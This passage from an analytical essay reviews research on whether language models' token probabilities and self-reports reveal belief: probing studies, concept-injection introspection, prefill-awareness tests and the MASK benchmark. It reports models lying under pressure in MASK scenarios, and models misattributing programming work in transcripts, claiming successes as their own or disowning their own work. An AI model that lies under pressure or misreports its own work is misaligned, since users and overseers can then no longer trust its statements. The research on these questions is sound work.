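Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The answer's own probability ranks the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs, the probability of "True" does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

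For all three models, the probe did better than every measure based on token probabilities. It beat the best of these by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of the questions, a model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked the correct answers above every wrong one.

These results make a low token probability weaker evidence that a model doesn't know an answer or disbelieves it. Gemma almost never writes "Volvo Buses", but something in its internal activity distinguishes that answer from the BMW ones. However, token probabilities were nearly as good as the probe for choosing among answers that a model had written. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose from the 1,000 answers a model had written, average accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when they chose the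 most probable answer.

A signal that a probe can detect is not necessarily a belief. Yamin and colleagues object that researchers train probes on labelled answers, which brings in information from outside the model. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the training and test questions separate and training mostly on questions the model already answered correctly. A linear probe can also store little information about buses, so it probably found the information in the network.

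It is harder to establish whether the network uses that information. Herrmann and Levinstein count something as a belief only if it affects what the model does. A fact that never appears in 1,000 answers to a question has at most a very small effect on how the model answers it, so by this standard knowledge looks less like a belief the more deeply it is hidden.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 70B shows that a probe can read a signal from a model's activity even when that signal doesn't clearly affect the output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found patterns in the activity that tracked how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, but pushing the activity along those patterns hardly changed the spread. They also found a pattern that tracked how surprising the latest token was, and pushing along that one did change the spread. Gekhman and colleagues'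 comparison of scores doesn't show whether the signal their probe found affects the model's output.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can also assign high token probabilities to a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts, then asked them again after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are preparing for a hard test, with Alice asking the questions and Bob answering.

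Simhi and colleagues kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold. With the child's introduction, about a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability above .5 in the base version of Mistral 7B and above .9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

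The confident errors under the two introductions fell on the same questions more often than chance would predict, so they weren't just random noise. For the base Mistral model on one set of trivia questions, the two groups of errors overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random groups of errors of the same size. A company that accepted every answer above the threshold would therefore let through some of the same mistakes repeatedly.

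This weakens the reading of a high probability as well-founded confidence, but it doesn't show that the model is sure of something it knows to be false. Simhi and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if it answers the plain question correctly. The Alice and Bob introduction says that Alice is the cleverer student and that Bob only needs to pass, so a high probability on a wrong answer may be a sensible prediction of what Bob would write. Similarly, a prompt full of conspiracy theories made another model less truthful. The child's introduction is harder to explain this way, because the child asks the question and someone else answers it. Even there, the result may show only that the model's prediction changes with the surrounding text, which would be a poor reason to say that it believes either answer.

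### Asking a model whether it meant what it wrote

Some companies let users "prefill" a chatbot's reply: the user writes the beginning, and the model continues as though the words were its own. Researchers can use this for a kind of disavowal test, by putting words into the reply and then asking the model whether it meant them.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

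Lindsey then altered the model's internal activity to see what this reply depended on. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Adding this pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its reply, could lead the model to accept the word as intended. The model also invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

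The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. As controls, Lindsey either added the pattern for an unrelated word or added the right pattern only after the prefilled word. Adding the right pattern afterwards did not have a similar effect, so the timing mattered as well as the word. This suggests that the model's reply drew partly on its earlier internal state, not only on rereading the conversation.

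The fall in disavowals was significant only when Lindsey added the pattern within a certain range of the network's layers, with the largest effect slightly past the middle. Disavowals fell most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed some effect. Such self-reports are unreliable. In a separate test in the same study, Lindsey added a pattern and asked Opus 4.1 whether it detected an injected thought. Even at the best settings, it detected the thought and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials.

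If the model answered only by checking how probable the word had been, its disavowal would give no information beyond the token probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey found evidence against this explanation in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and prefilled its answer with a few words about haggis. The model could report that somebody had prefilled its answer, apparently by comparing those words with a topic it had already chosen while reading the request.

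Replacing the stored information about the open request with information from a request to describe haggis stopped the model from detecting the prefill. Across five subjects, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" had been between .56 and .99, and it fell below .01 for four of them and to .16 for the fifth. The part of the change that involved the model's representations of surprise and spread had no effect on the verdict. A disavowal can therefore depend on something other than the token probability of the disowned words, at least in this model.

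In the same study, post-trained models' next-token probabilities were more concentrated when the models continued their own text than when they continued similar text by other models. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference. A chatbot's tokens may therefore have high probabilities partly because the preceding text is its own, whether or not that text is true.

The disavowal test shows that a model can sometimes distinguish its own choices from words that other people have put into its reply, but it doesn't show whether the model endorses what it wrote. In Goffman's terms, it checks whether the model was the author of the words, who chose them, rather than the principal, whose position they express. A novelist means to write every word of a villain's speech without endorsing it, and a chatbot that wrote the countess's line about the wine could likewise truthfully report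 that it had meant to write "safe". People can also endorse words that someone else wrote, as they do when they sign a petition.

### Disowning the words and going back on them

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing endorsement. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee, and kept those on which a model made the same choice across seven paraphrases. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the opposite choice. They checked whether the model identified the text as not its own when asked, and whether it returned to its usual choice.

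Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the opposing texts, depending on where they were inserted, and never flagged its own. It often either flagged the inserted text or returned to its usual choice, but not both. When the inserted text formed the start of its answer, it flagged the text but still went along with it in 28% of trials, and returned to its usual choice without flagging the text in 12%. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, these figures were 4% and 28%.

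Claude models flagged inserted reasoning as not their own much more often when another model had rewritten it in its own style. The rewriting had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual choice, which depended far more on which side the text had argued for. Returning to the usual choice is therefore better evidence of a stance than disowning the words, which seems to be largely a reaction to how they sound.

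Longer transcripts gave further reasons not to take disavowals at face value. Some models were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything in the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful work. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages.

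Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot favours higher taxes could use the stronger half of this test by inserting a paragraph in the chatbot's name that argues for lower taxes, then checking whether the chatbot returns to its earlier position. Wang and colleagues excluded politics from their questions, so they didn't measure how firmly models hold political positions. They also caution that a model may return to its usual answer out of habit, without recognising that anyone has tampered with the text. That matters less for a test of endorsement, because people can also stick to their opinions without noticing that someone is trying to change them.

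### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models, like people, sometimes assert things that they would deny in another setting. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about the fact, for example in a grant proposal or a press release. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally.

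The model answers the neutral question three times, and if the question has only two possible answers, it also answers two indirect questions. Ren and colleagues treat a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief and count a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. They don't count evasive replies as lies, or cases where the neutral answers disagree. This separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that consistently gives the wrong poverty rate is mistaken but not lying.

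Every model listed by name lied on at least a quarter of the examples, including Grok 2 (63%), GPT-4o (44.5%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.6%). Newer models have long since replaced these three. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate answers to neutral prompts (a correlation of .87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−.60). Another language model marked the answers, and its verdicts agreed with human ones on 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

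MASK scores written statements rather than probabilities, but it still weakens any inference from a high token probability to endorsement. If a model makes the same false statement every time a press officer asks for a statement, the statement as a whole must have a high probability in that context. The contrary statement can be equally probable when somebody asks neutrally. A reader who saw only the first probability would conclude that the model endorsed a claim it consistently denies elsewhere.

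Ren and colleagues reasonably treat a model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief, but they do so by definition. Smolin and Wilder provide some independent support, since strong models' plain statements of probability predicted their decisions well. The sceptic's objection still applies, because the neutral prompt may just happen to call for accuracy.

"Lie" may also be too strong for some of the examples. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement made with the intent to cause a false belief, but they build that intent into the scenarios and don't check for it in the model. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to produce disinformation. A speechwriter who supplies a false line for a minister may be behaving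 badly, but the line expresses the minister's position. If the model is in the speechwriter's place, even highly probable words aren't evidence of its own position.

Ren and colleagues left out subjective and widely debated claims, so their scores don't measure whether models misstate political opinions under pressure. Researchers would need a neutral answer that stays the same across wordings before they could extend the method to taxes, and many models in the opinion surveys failed to give one.
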